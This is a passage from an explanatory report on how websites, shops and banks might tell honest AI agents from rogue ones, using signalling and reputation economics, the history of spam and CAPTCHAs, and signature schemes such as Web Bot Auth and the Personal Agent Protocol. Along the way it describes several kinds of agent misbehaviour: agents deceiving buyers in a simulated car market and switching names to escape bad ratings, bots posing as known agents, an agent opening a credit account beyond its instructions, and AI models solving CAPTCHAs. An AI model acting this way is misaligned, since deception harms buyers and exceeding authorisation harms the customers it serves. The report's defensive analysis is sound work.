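One way economists have proposed for honest sellers to stand out is signalling. Michael Spence, another of the 2001 prizewinners, explained it with education. A degree can show an employer that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete. The Academy's paper stresses that a signal works only if sending it is sufficiently harder for bad senders than for good ones. A rogue agent can write "I am an honest agent" as easily as an honest one can, so the statement proves nothing. An independent security audit might work better, because a careless operator would have to fix its system before passing.

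Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies this reasoning to agents that hire other agents. He argues that honest agents can be told apart from dishonest ones when keeping up a false claim costs more than it earns. If a fake credential costs $50 and leads to a $200 fraud, rogue agents will buy it too. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a user study in which people chose between AI systems whose quality they couldn't see. It concludes that even a simple badge can help people avoid bad systems, if low ratings reliably mark the bad ones.

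Akerlof's examples include guarantees, which move the risk from the buyer to the seller. An agent's operator could promise to repay 90% of any loss its agent causes. The shop's loss from a rogue visit would then fall from $200 to $20, and the share of rogue visits it could tolerate would rise from 1% to 9%. The promise would also cost a careful operator much less than a careless one. If 1 visit in 100 goes wrong, the operator pays an average of $1.80 per visit, but if 1 in 10,000 does, it pays less than 2 cents. This works only if the shop can trace the agent to its operator and the operator has the money to pay.

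A bond deals with the second problem because the operator hands over money in advance and loses it if its agent misbehaves. To deter a $200 fraud that has a 50% chance of being discovered, the bond must be more than $400. A bond won't deter a stranger who hijacks someone else's agent, since the stranger has no money at stake, but it gives the operator a reason to guard against hijacking. Bonds can also shut out honest agents that are short of money. Tenner found a job market for AI agents that required no identification, but it had only $4.75, and the only job it could have finished in time required a stake of $13.27 for a prize of $10.50.

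### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Reputation requires nothing up front, but it works only if a bad reputation is hard to get rid of. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people online can change their names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheats get nothing. After every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

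When players have permanent names, everyone can cooperate, because the others will punish a cheat in the next round. A player who can change names freely can cheat and then return as an apparent newcomer. Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Established players often cheat the newcomers, who cooperate anyway in order to become established themselves. Changing names is then no longer attractive, because the player would have to go through this treatment again.

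Honest newcomers suffer for something they haven't done, and the whole group is worse off. If a share α of the players is new in each round, the average score drops from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). With 10% new players, it is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where a few players cheat out of malice or by mistake. Trusting newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round would rarely help them, because in a large group somebody nearly always has. A lasting rogue population would have much the same effect on the web. Some apparently new agents would always be ones a website had banned the day before, so the website would have reason to suspect every new agent.

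Some websites already restrict new accounts. One Lemmy forum deleted Tenner's post because its account was less than seven days old, and an agent with a day to finish its work can't wait a week. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that distrust affects new agents most, leaving them fewer chances to gain experience and build a record. Even an established agent may have to start again if its provider changes the AI model behind it. Mittal notes that a provider can do this without changing how it describes the agent, and proposes that evidence about the old version should then expire.

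*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which AI agents played all twelve sellers and all twelve buyers. One deceiver controlled several of the sellers and passed off poor cars as better ones. When buyers' ratings pushed one of its names below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the deceiver replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8. As the number of dishonest sellers rose from three to nine, bids fell from about ten per round to six. Some of that drop is to be expected, because there were fewer honest sellers to buy from. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the deceiver's names sank to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't use the difference consistently. In a market with six dishonest sellers, telling the buyers to compare price, description and reputation cut the deceiver's share of revenue by roughly 30%. The simulation gave new names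 a generous starting score, and Friedman and Resnick's result is a reason not to do that.

Charging for new names would also discourage cheats from changing them, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee can be too high for poor honest players and still too low to stop rich dishonest ones. They preferred to let each person get only one pseudonym in a given community, without revealing who they are. For agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the person or company behind them, because agents are easy to copy and one person may have good reasons to run several.

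### What would stop the unravelling?

The most useful change would be for businesses to judge each operator separately. Suppose two operators send the shop equal numbers of agents. One visit in 10,000 is rogue for the first operator, and one in 20 for the second. About 2.5% of their combined visits are rogue, so if the shop can't tell the operators apart, it refuses both. If it can, it admits the first and refuses the second, so the first operator benefits from its care. This works only if the shop has reliable proof of who sent each agent and the second operator can't easily come back under a new name.

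Honest agents also need a reason to declare themselves. A shop could let declared agents search its catalogue and fill a basket without a CAPTCHA, then ask the customer to approve the payment. If this limited the damage from a rogue agent to $5 of wasted effort, the shop could tolerate 2 rogue visits in every 7. The customer would lose some convenience, but much less than if the shop refused the agent.

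A new operator would still have to build a record. To be 95% confident that an operator's rogue share is below its 1% limit, the shop needs about 300 consecutive visits with no rogue ones, assuming that rogue visits occur independently and that it recognises them afterwards. The bank needs about 150,000. A large AI company could supply that many quickly, but a hobbyist with one agent might never manage it. Akerlof warned in 1970 that institutions that compensate for missing trust tend to be large and to concentrate power.

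## What do spam filters, CAPTCHAs and robots.txt teach about shutting out bots?

Akerlof's warning has largely come true for email. Anyone can still set up a mail server and write to anyone else, but after about thirty years of fighting spam, a handful of large companies decide whether most of those messages reach an inbox. Over roughly the same period, websites have tried to control bots with CAPTCHAs and with robots.txt, the file in which Amazon listed the AI crawlers it did not want. Neither has led to as stable a system as email has.

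### How spammers got around blocklists

In the early 1990s many mail servers were open relays, which passed on messages from anyone to anyone. A spammer could give a stranger's server one message and a long list of recipients, and the server would send a copy to each. Administrators began sharing blocklists of network addresses that had sent spam, and refused mail from those addresses. Most operators of open relays closed them to stay off the lists.

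Spammers then needed other machines with clean addresses. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) explains that blocklists pushed them into using large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Mail providers also began to filter for words and patterns typical of spam, so spammers wrote software that made every message slightly different. They also sent more messages to make up for the ones that filters caught. By 2008 they were sending an estimated 120 billion a day.

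Blocklists could flag hijacked computers quickly. Kanich and colleagues watched about 41,000 hijacked computers report back to one botnet, and 81% of them appeared on a widely used blocklist. Half of the newly listed computers were added within an hour and a half of receiving their orders. But a blocklist protects only the mail servers that use it, and many small servers seemed to have no effective filter. Servers that used the list would also refuse legitimate mail from a listed address, even though the computer's owner was a victim too.

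### What spam earned and what it cost

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated this botnet, called Storm, and found out how much money spam made. Storm's owners sent orders to the hijacked computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and altered the orders passing through, so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites.

Over 26 days, the altered orders produced almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. Only 28 people reached the purchase page, one for every 12.5 million messages. If all 28 had paid, they would have spent $2,731.88.

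The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's network, which would put the whole campaign's sales at around $7,000 a day. Spam delivery then retailed at a little under $80 per million messages, so sending the 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times the sales they produced. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that the botnet's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, because they had studied only one botnet for a short time. But if margins were this thin elsewhere, a modest rise in costs could put a spammer out of business.

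Spam cost everyone else far more than it earned the spammers. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or $1 for every $100 of harm. Some engineers proposed charging senders a tiny fee for each message, or making their computers solve a puzzle before sending it, but neither idea was widely adopted.

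### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Email also had a problem with forged senders. The original protocol let anyone write any address in the "From" line, so a message that appeared to come from a bank could come from a hijacked laptop. Mail providers gradually adopted three checks, each proving something slightly different.

With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. SPF often fails when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the list. And because SPF checks a return address that readers don't normally see, the visible "From" line can still be false.

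With DKIM, the sending server signs the message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key. The receiver can then confirm that someone with the domain's private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature usually remains valid after forwarding, but the signing domain may differ from the one in the "From" line.

DMARC closes this gap. A message passes only if the domain the reader sees matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to deliver failing messages anyway, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

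A spammer can pass all three checks by registering a new domain for a few dollars and setting up the records correctly. The checks make it harder to pose as a bank, but they don't show whether anyone wants the message. They do let mailbox providers give each domain a reputation based on how often people mark its messages as spam, because a spammer can no longer easily damage another domain's reputation or take advantage of a good one.

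In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to pass these checks. Google applied the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users. It also told these senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%, or 15 complaints in 5,000 messages.

### Why small mail servers struggle

A small mail server can meet every published rule and still have trouble getting its mail delivered, because a sender has to send a lot of mail to build a reputation. A family's server that sends twenty messages a day has almost no record compared with a company that sends a million. If the family rents the server from a hosting company, spammers may be using nearby addresses, and some blocklists block whole ranges of addresses at once. A large email provider can also put the family's mail in the junk folder without telling the family, who may then not know what to fix.

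Carlos Fenollosa, a programmer who had run his own mail server for 23 years, gave up in 2022 because the large providers no longer reliably delivered his messages. Many small organisations avoid the problem by paying Google or Microsoft to handle their email. Nobody has banned independent mail servers, and spam is now a minor nuisance for most users. The drawback is that a newcomer depends on the private judgement of a few companies and has little chance to appeal.

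### Cutting off the money

Researchers also looked for weak points in how spammers got paid. Much spam advertised shops run by affiliate programmes. Spammers brought in customers for a commission, typically 40% for pharmaceuticals, and the programme took the payments and arranged delivery. To accept Visa or MasterCard, a programme needed an account at a bank willing to serve such a business.

In 2011 researchers placed orders with shops advertised by spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for the shops behind more than 95% of the spam they studied. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), which shares some authors with that study, explains why this mattered. A seller can replace a lost domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but a new bank account can take weeks to arrange. The old bank may also keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it held back to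 cover refunds and fines.

Companies whose products the shops counterfeited began to use this weakness. An investigator would buy something, identify the shop's bank from the transaction and complain to the card network. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the network then warned the bank, which could investigate and contest the complaint. If it didn't, it had to stop the sales or face escalating fines.

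McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, placing orders to see which bank accounts still worked. When an account disappeared after a complaint, the programme's next sale went through a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 45% when nobody had complained. Sales stopped in 21% of the cases with a complaint and 18% of those without, so complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks.

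They did far more damage to sellers of counterfeit software. The campaign against these sellers covered every programme and targeted each new account, so even banks used to risky customers had little reason to accept them. Many of the sellers closed, though two kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that was complaining.

The pharmacies survived better. Some spread their sales over several banks, and others disguised what they were selling. The share of the pharmacies' transactions that carried a false category, such as groceries, rose from around 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Some pharmacies also tried to keep out undercover buyers by telephoning new customers or asking for a scan of a driving licence. These identity checks drove away real customers too, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

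This kind of pressure can still work when a seller can switch to cryptocurrency. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied a leaked database from vDOS, a service that people paid to knock websites offline. After researchers and law enforcement disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS moved to Bitcoin fairly easily, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to follow.

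### How CAPTCHAs stopped working

Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues set out the theory of CAPTCHAs in 2003. They proposed building each test on a problem that computers could not yet solve. The test would keep bots out until somebody wrote a program that passed it, which would be an advance in artificial intelligence. Websites would then need a test built on a harder problem.

The first popular CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. Later ones, including Google's reCAPTCHA, asked visitors to select the squares of a picture that showed an object such as a fire hydrant. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, and 94% of those use visual ones.

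Programs also learned to solve image puzzles. In 2016 a research team solved about 71% of reCAPTCHA's. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer solved 100%, and found no significant difference in how many puzzles people and bots had to solve to get through. Sivakorn and Gottlieb then used free AI models to pass 92.6% of 500 sessions, and concluded that visual puzzles may no longer be useful.

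Bots often do better than people on CAPTCHAs. In trials with 1,400 people, reCAPTCHA's image puzzles took an average of 15 to 26 seconds, and people answered about 81% correctly. A bot in an earlier experiment took 17.5 seconds and got 85% right. The gap was wider for distorted text, where people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time, while the best bots took less than a second or reached 99.8% accuracy.

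If a million people each spend 20 seconds on a CAPTCHA, they lose more than 5,500 hours in total. Older people tend to take longer. Some people give up and leave, so the website loses customers.

CAPTCHAs can shut disabled people out completely. A blind person cannot pick out a fire hydrant in a photograph. Many websites offer a recording to type out instead, but this doesn't help someone who is both deaf and blind, and bots can attack it with speech recognition software. Making the recording noisier to stop that software also makes it harder for people to understand.

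### From puzzles to reputation scores

Google responded by relying less on puzzles. The newest version of reCAPTCHA that Sivakorn and Gottlieb describe scores each visit without showing a test, from 0 for highly suspicious to 1 for very likely human, and the website sets the minimum score it requires. Visitors who score too low may still have to solve a picture puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb consider this fallback the weakest part of the system, because it gives the visitors that look most like bots a test that bots can pass.

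Plesner and colleagues found evidence that the older, checkbox version also depends heavily on cookies and browsing history. Someone who has been signed in to Google for years may get through with one click. Someone who blocks tracking to protect their privacy, or who uses a new computer, is more likely to have to spend time on a puzzle.

This also makes the treatment of AI agents rather arbitrary. Sivakorn and Gottlieb point out that a bot may pass because its browser is signed in to a trusted account. A shopping agent could therefore get through when it runs in its user's own browser but face a puzzle when it runs in a data centre.

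Researchers are still trying to design tests that AI agents fail. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes a set that people passed 98.8% of the time on their first attempt, while agents running on several AI models mostly failed. The agents often looked at the right part of the screen but did the wrong thing, such as clicking "submit" when they needed to drag an object. This weakness may not last, since AI companies have released several generations of models since the experiment in February 2026. *HLL* (2026), a benchmark with ten families of CAPTCHAs, includes a harder setting where the agent must give the right answer and pass checks on how it behaved while solving the CAPTCHA.

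Even a perfect test for telling humans from bots would not help a shop that wants to admit its customers' agents. It would block honest agents, because they are programs, while a criminal can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. An imperfect test may be worse, since CAPTCHAs helped to stop Tenner, which described itself as Schneier's agent, but a less scrupulous agent could have tried to solve them.

### Robots.txt and the AI crawlers

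Robots.txt began in 1994 as a voluntary convention. A website's owner puts a text file at a standard address, naming bots and the pages they should not visit. The original purpose was mainly to stop crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk, from overloading servers. The file can't block a bot that ignores it, but the convention worked reasonably well for years because search companies wanted to stay on good terms with website owners, who wanted people to find their sites.

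AI companies changed this bargain. A search engine sends visitors to a page, but a model trained on that page may answer their questions without sending anyone. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* reports on a 2024 study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of academics from MIT and other universities. Of the 14,000 websites they examined, the share that fully refused AI crawlers rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to about 5% a year later. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, 28% had added restrictions.

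*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) tracked more than 40,000 popular websites until October 2024. By then, between 12% and 14% of the largest sites, and 8% to 10% of the rest, completely disallowed at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files. These shares jumped after OpenAI announced its crawlers' names in 2023, which allowed website owners to list them in robots.txt. They rose again after August 2024, around the time the EU's AI Act came into force.

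The restrictions are poorly targeted. Shayne Longpre, who led the Data Provenance Initiative's study, told 404 Media that site owners can't go through hundreds of crawlers one by one, so they mostly block OpenAI's and overlook those of less famous companies. Robots.txt also gives owners no easy way to refuse commercial use while allowing academic research. Longpre worried that owners would start to block every kind of crawler, including those used by web archives and search engines.

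Small creators have had less control than large publishers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. They also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that most were on hosting services that don't let the artist edit the file. Many artists also doubted that it would work. One reasoned that if copyright doesn't stop AI companies, "a polite notice on a website" wouldn't either.

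Liu and colleagues set up their own websites and found that most large AI companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt, though ByteDance's did not. Most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not obey it either. Their operators can argue that an assistant looking something up for a user is more like a person opening a page than a crawler collecting training data. The same disagreement now affects shopping agents.

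Site owners who no longer trust crawlers to obey robots.txt can block them. Their servers can return an error, demand a CAPTCHA or serve fake pages. The news publishers' allowlists go further by shutting out every crawler that isn't listed.

Some sites have let crawlers back in in return for payment. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the websites that Liu and colleagues followed removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence to their content. Another 79 sites explicitly invited the crawler. Some of these were shopping sites that may have wanted AI systems to send them customers, and some were popular sources of misinformation that may have wanted to influence what the models learned.

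### Which lessons apply to AI agents?

The biggest difference between spam and agents is that an agent may bring a customer. A mail provider loses nothing by deleting an advertisement for fake pills, so it can keep tightening its filter until it starts blocking real mail. The history of robots.txt is a better guide to how websites may treat agents, because websites lifted their restrictions when an AI company offered money or traffic. Retailers may do the same for agents, as Walmart and others already have for Muse. Researchers, archives and hobbyists have less to offer, so they are more likely to stay blocked.

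A spam filter can send a doubtful message to the junk folder, where the recipient can recover it if the filter was wrong. Asking customers to approve their agents' payments would similarly let them correct a bank's mistakes. But a bank could not let through one rogue agent in a hundred, an error rate that is acceptable for spam because the recipient can delete a message in a few seconds.

Email's sender checks probably carry over best to agents, with the same main limitation. A signature can tie an agent's request to an operator and let that operator build a reputation, but a newly registered operator can sign requests just as a spammer can sign email. Adoption may also be slow. DMARC appeared in 2012, and Google and Yahoo didn't require it of bulk senders until 2024. Adoption might be faster for agents if a few large retailers and banks agreed on what they would accept.

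Cutting off payments would hurt rogue agents that sold things to ordinary people, for the same reason it hurt vDOS. It would do less against agents that steal cryptocurrency or trade with each other. However, rogue agents may find it harder than spammers did to survive on tiny profits. Storm's software could run on almost any hijacked home computer, whereas the most capable AI models need expensive hardware that one sale per 12.5 million attempts would not pay for.

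## How can an agent prove who sent it?

An agent can prove who sent it by attaching a cryptographic signature to each request, much as mail servers do with DKIM. Companies were using or testing several such schemes in late 2026. Some identify only the operator, while others also identify the customer the agent is working for and show what that customer has allowed it to do.

### Bots that pose as well-known agents

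A program sends its name with its requests as plain text, so a ticket tout's bot can use the name of ChatGPT's agent. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* describes research by the security company Radware on malicious bots that pose as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is.

Impersonating a legitimate bot is more useful to a criminal than it used to be. Websites could once assume that a good bot, such as a search engine's crawler, would only read pages. A shopping agent also has to log in, fill in forms and pay. A website that wants its business must let it submit data, and a bot that impersonates the agent gets the same access. AI companies also verify their agents in different ways, so an impostor can choose the agent that is easiest to imitate.

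Radware recommends checking that a visitor's network address belongs to the company it claims to come from. This catches careless impostors, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why addresses are a poor way to identify visitors. Many operators rent computers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses, and an address may have a bad reputation from an earlier tenant. Operators could buy their own block of addresses, but that is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. Radware also suggests harder CAPTCHAs for visitors that try to change something, but these would stop honest agents too.

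An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. Two business partners can manage this, but an agent that may visit any site on the web would need millions of such agreements. If it used one password everywhere, any site could leak it.

### How signatures avoid sharing a secret

Public-key signatures, which DKIM also uses, avoid this problem because the operator publishes its public key and keeps its private key secret. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, a string of characters that is valid only for that message. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to sign a new message. To learn who signed the message, a website still needs a reliable way to find out whose public key it is.

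### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth applies this method to visits by bots and agents. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google are writing the specification at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The specification uses the signature format from RFC 9421, a 2024 standard.

Suppose an operator that owns the domain agents.example sends its agent to shop.example to look for a washing machine.

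1. The operator publishes its public key in a file at a fixed location on agents.example.
2. The agent signs parts of its request with the private key. It must sign at least the shop's domain and the operator's address, and include the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The shop reads the operator's address from the request, fetches the public key from there, and checks the signature and the expiry time. It keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
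4. The shop applies its own policy. It might admit the agent, limit how many pages it can open in a minute, or refuse it.

The agent's request could look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /washing-machines HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796468400;expires=1796468700;
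    keyid="Qm7x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k9Tz...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GET /washing-machines | The agent wants to read this page |
| Host | The website it is visiting |
| Signature-Agent | Where the shop can find the operator's public key |
| The list in brackets | The signature covers the type of request, the website, the page and the operator's address |
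| created and expires | The signature is valid from 11:00 to 11:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| keyid | Which of the operator's keys to use |
| tag | The signature follows the Web Bot Auth rules |
| Signature | The signature itself |

An impostor could write every line except the last, which requires the private key. It could also copy the whole request and resend it, but the copy would work only for reading the same page, and only until 11:05. If an agent signs only the required minimum, a copy of its signature would work for any page on the shop's site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

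They also let the agent choose whether to sign the body of a request, which carries the contents of an order form. Most bots only read pages, and requiring a signed body would force every agent to assemble it in full before sending it. A crawler can reasonably leave the body unsigned, but a shopping agent should sign its orders. Otherwise, a dishonest intermediary that handles the request could change the delivery address without invalidating the signature.

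Anyone who steals the private key can sign whatever they like. The operator can delete the matching public key from its file, but it has no way to warn websites that have kept a copy. In Meunier and Major's example, websites may keep the file for a day, so a stolen key could keep working for that long after the deletion.

### What a signature proves about the operator

A valid signature links a request to a web address. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator can also abandon its address and start again under another, and their scheme is not meant to prevent this. They designed it for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

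Recognizing an operator is still useful because a shop that wants to see 300 visits without a rogue one before trusting that operator needs to know which visits came from it. Signatures let the shop identify those visits even when the agents keep changing network addresses. They also stop an impostor from spoiling the operator's record, unless the impostor steals the key. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a standard format for operators to describe the agent behind a key.

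The signature identifies the operator rather than its customer. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. If a million people use the same shopping agent, their requests can all carry signatures from one key.

When a website can't fetch an operator's key, it should treat the visitor as unverified rather than as an impostor, since the operator's server may just be down, and fall back on its other checks. A missing signature doesn't mean anything by itself either, because most web requests are unsigned. That could change if signing became common enough for websites to require it.

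### Web Bot Auth in late 2026

Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025. The IETF's working group aimed to finish a standard by April 2026, but the September version was still a working draft.

Meunier and Major list more than a dozen programs that create or check the signatures, including a module for the widely used Apache web server. But the specification has changed since people started using it. Earlier drafts used a different format for the operator's address, and some software still sends it. Websites are allowed but not required to accept the old format, so an agent could sign its requests correctly under the earlier rules and still count as unverified.

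Cloudflare's support matters more than most companies' because so many websites already use its services, and it can check signatures for them so they don't have to install anything. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. Other operators have more reason to sign theirs if websites treat signed requests better than unsigned ones, but each website decides that for itself.

### Who sent the agent, and what may it do?

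Suppose a customer asks her agent to return a jacket. The shop needs to know that she allowed this, which the operator's signature can't show. Agents usually log in with the customer's password instead, but then they can do everything she can, including changing her address or ordering a second jacket. If the shop objects to this, its only option is to block the agent.

The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, offers something in between. Meta announced it on 6 October 2026 with Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for businesses. Shopify, Stripe and Walmart were among the first partners. The protocol's home page, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, gives the example of a hotel that could let any agent search for rooms, show a guest's reservations only after she signs in, and ask for her approval before the agent books anything.

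The same page describes a fictional agent, Atlas, trying to return a jacket to a shop called Manzanita Supply. Atlas starts by reading a file named poppy.json at a fixed location on the shop's website. The file gives the shop's name, the address of its sign-in server and the ways an agent can deal with the shop. These may be ordinary web pages, an API (a connection for programs) or the shop's own AI agent. Atlas also checks that the sign-in server lists Manzanita's domain, so that a fraudulent site can't pass off Manzanita's server as its own.

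Atlas can ask about the returns policy without signing in. When the shop needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's own page through OAuth, an established standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. She chooses whether Atlas may view her account, make changes or both. A shop can also let agents sign in with the customer's email address and password, but then the agent handles her password.

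During the visit, Atlas identifies itself with a session token, a short-lived digital pass. In *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, Charles (2026) describes how his company's software does this under the first draft. The token works only with the agent's private key, and the agent must produce a new proof for every request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The customer's permission can outlast the visit, but she or the shop can revoke it.

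### Version 1.0 and its gaps

The protocol went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane (2026) in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, and Sierra released version 1.0 on 13 November. Park (2026) describes the changes in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. The first draft had only two levels of access, reading and writing. In version 1.0, a company can define its own levels, such as seeing orders, changing orders or editing delivery addresses, and can warn that some changes are irreversible.

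Sierra reported more than 100 partners by then. Every Shopify store publishes a poppy.json file automatically, and Meta's Muse checks for one on each site it visits. But as of 11 October, Amazon, Google and Anthropic were all missing from the partner lists, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) by the independent tracker poppy.md. Amazon's absence is unsurprising because it was blocking Muse at the time.

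A site may also publish a file that some agents can't use. On 17 November Park checked three Shopify stores and Mercury, a financial company that offers banking services, and all four still had files written for version 0.4. That version is incompatible with the new one, 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use any of the files.

The services were at different stages. Mercury's customers could have an agent check balances, sort expenses and request transfers, subject to their accounts' approval rules. Turkish Airlines let agents look up fares and find a booking by reference number and surname, but agents could not yet complete a purchase within the conversation. Sierra also listed the lender Synchrony among the companies using the protocol, but described it in the announcement as still exploring how to use it.

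Some checks are still weak. An agent can look up a Turkish Airlines booking with a reference number and a surname, which prove that it has seen the booking details but not that the passenger sent the agent. Airlines have long accepted this risk with human visitors, but agents could try stolen booking details much faster.

Even with a proper sign-in, permission covers a type of action, not a single task. A customer who lets Atlas return items so it can send back one jacket also lets it return her other purchases. A shop can reduce this risk by asking her to approve each return. Charles describes an extension in which the shop proposes an exact action, the customer approves it, and the agent then confirms. But signed approvals, and payments tied to an approval, were still planned features when version 1.0 came out. Until they arrive, a shop that learns of an approval through the agent must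 trust the agent or ask the customer directly.

The protocol also doesn't settle who pays if Atlas returns the wrong item. Neely (2026) raised this objection in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* three days after the announcement, and asked whether an agent without certification could still reach a business. He expects most customers to accept whatever permissions the agent recommends, which would give the company that sets the defaults a lot of influence. This seems likely to be a problem, since few people read the permission screens on their phones either. The named permissions in version 1.0 are more precise, but they also give customers more to read.

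### Visa's scheme for shopping and payments

Visa and Cloudflare launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) groups it with Web Bot Auth as a way to check which agent sent a request, and says a business may end up checking both Visa's signatures and the Personal Agent Protocol's permissions.

Visa's protocol uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth and adds information for shops. The agent indicates whether it is browsing or ready to pay, and it can include payment information and details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. Visa approves the agents that take part, so the shop relies on Visa's judgement as well as the signature.

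The shop could use the signature to confirm that an agent approved by Visa sent the washing machine order and the card details. The signature would not prove that the customer agreed to buy this machine at this price, and her bank could still decline the payment. Other companies are working on the checkout. OpenAI and Stripe, for example, have a protocol that lets an agent pay with a token.

### Two research proposals

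Web Bot Auth identifies an agent's operator but not the particular instance of the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. A website could use the ID to look up information about the system, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. The paper compares this to aviation, where an ID can refer to one particular Boeing 747 and also provide information about others of the same type.

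An ID for each instance would help the concert ticket seller tell two copies of a shopping agent apart. The seller could then limit each copy to, say, four tickets, but a tout could get around the limit by running a hundred copies unless the seller also knew that they all worked for the same person. Chan and colleagues thought that IDs were most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by making financial transactions.

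*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, including Chan, deals with the user's side by proposing to extend OAuth and a related sign-in standard with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, records that the user has authorised the agent and sets limits on what it may do. A website could check all three before accepting an order, and an investigator could later trace the order back to the user.

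They also proposed turning instructions in ordinary language into rules that a computer can enforce. "Find a washing machine for under £500" could become a spending limit of £500 and permission to buy one item. The rogue agent would then have had no permission to open a credit account to bring the price down. But the conversion could produce a rule loose enough to permit the credit account, or one so strict that it stops the agent from paying £10 for delivery.

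The six options below differ mainly in how much they establish about the customer. None of them proves the agent's intentions.

| | Operator | User | Permission | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | No proof | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Web Bot Auth | Control of the web address that publishes the key | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 | Which agent is using the session | Which account, once the customer signs in | Which types of action the customer allowed | Not yet included |
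| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa approved the agent | Optional details to help recognise the customer | No proof of what the customer allowed | That the agent sent the payment details |
| Chan and colleagues' agent IDs (proposal) | Which instance is running, with linked information about the system | Not the main purpose | Not the main purpose | No proof |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens (proposal) | Which agent the user authorised | Who authorised it | What the agent may do, within set limits | Only a spending limit, if the user sets one |

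## Would cryptographic proof keep rogue agents out?

Cryptographic proof would keep out some rogue agents that have no operator. It would do little to stop a company's agent that has overstepped its instructions, or a legitimate agent that an outsider has hijacked, because both can have valid keys. It would be more useful after an attack, for identifying whose agent was responsible. Most of these benefits depend on websites turning away agents that don't sign their requests, which is difficult because people's browsers don't sign theirs either.

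### Agents with no operator

A rogue agent that pays for its own server has no company to vouch for it. If a website admits only approved operators, the agent has to steal an approved key, get one of its own or pass as a person.

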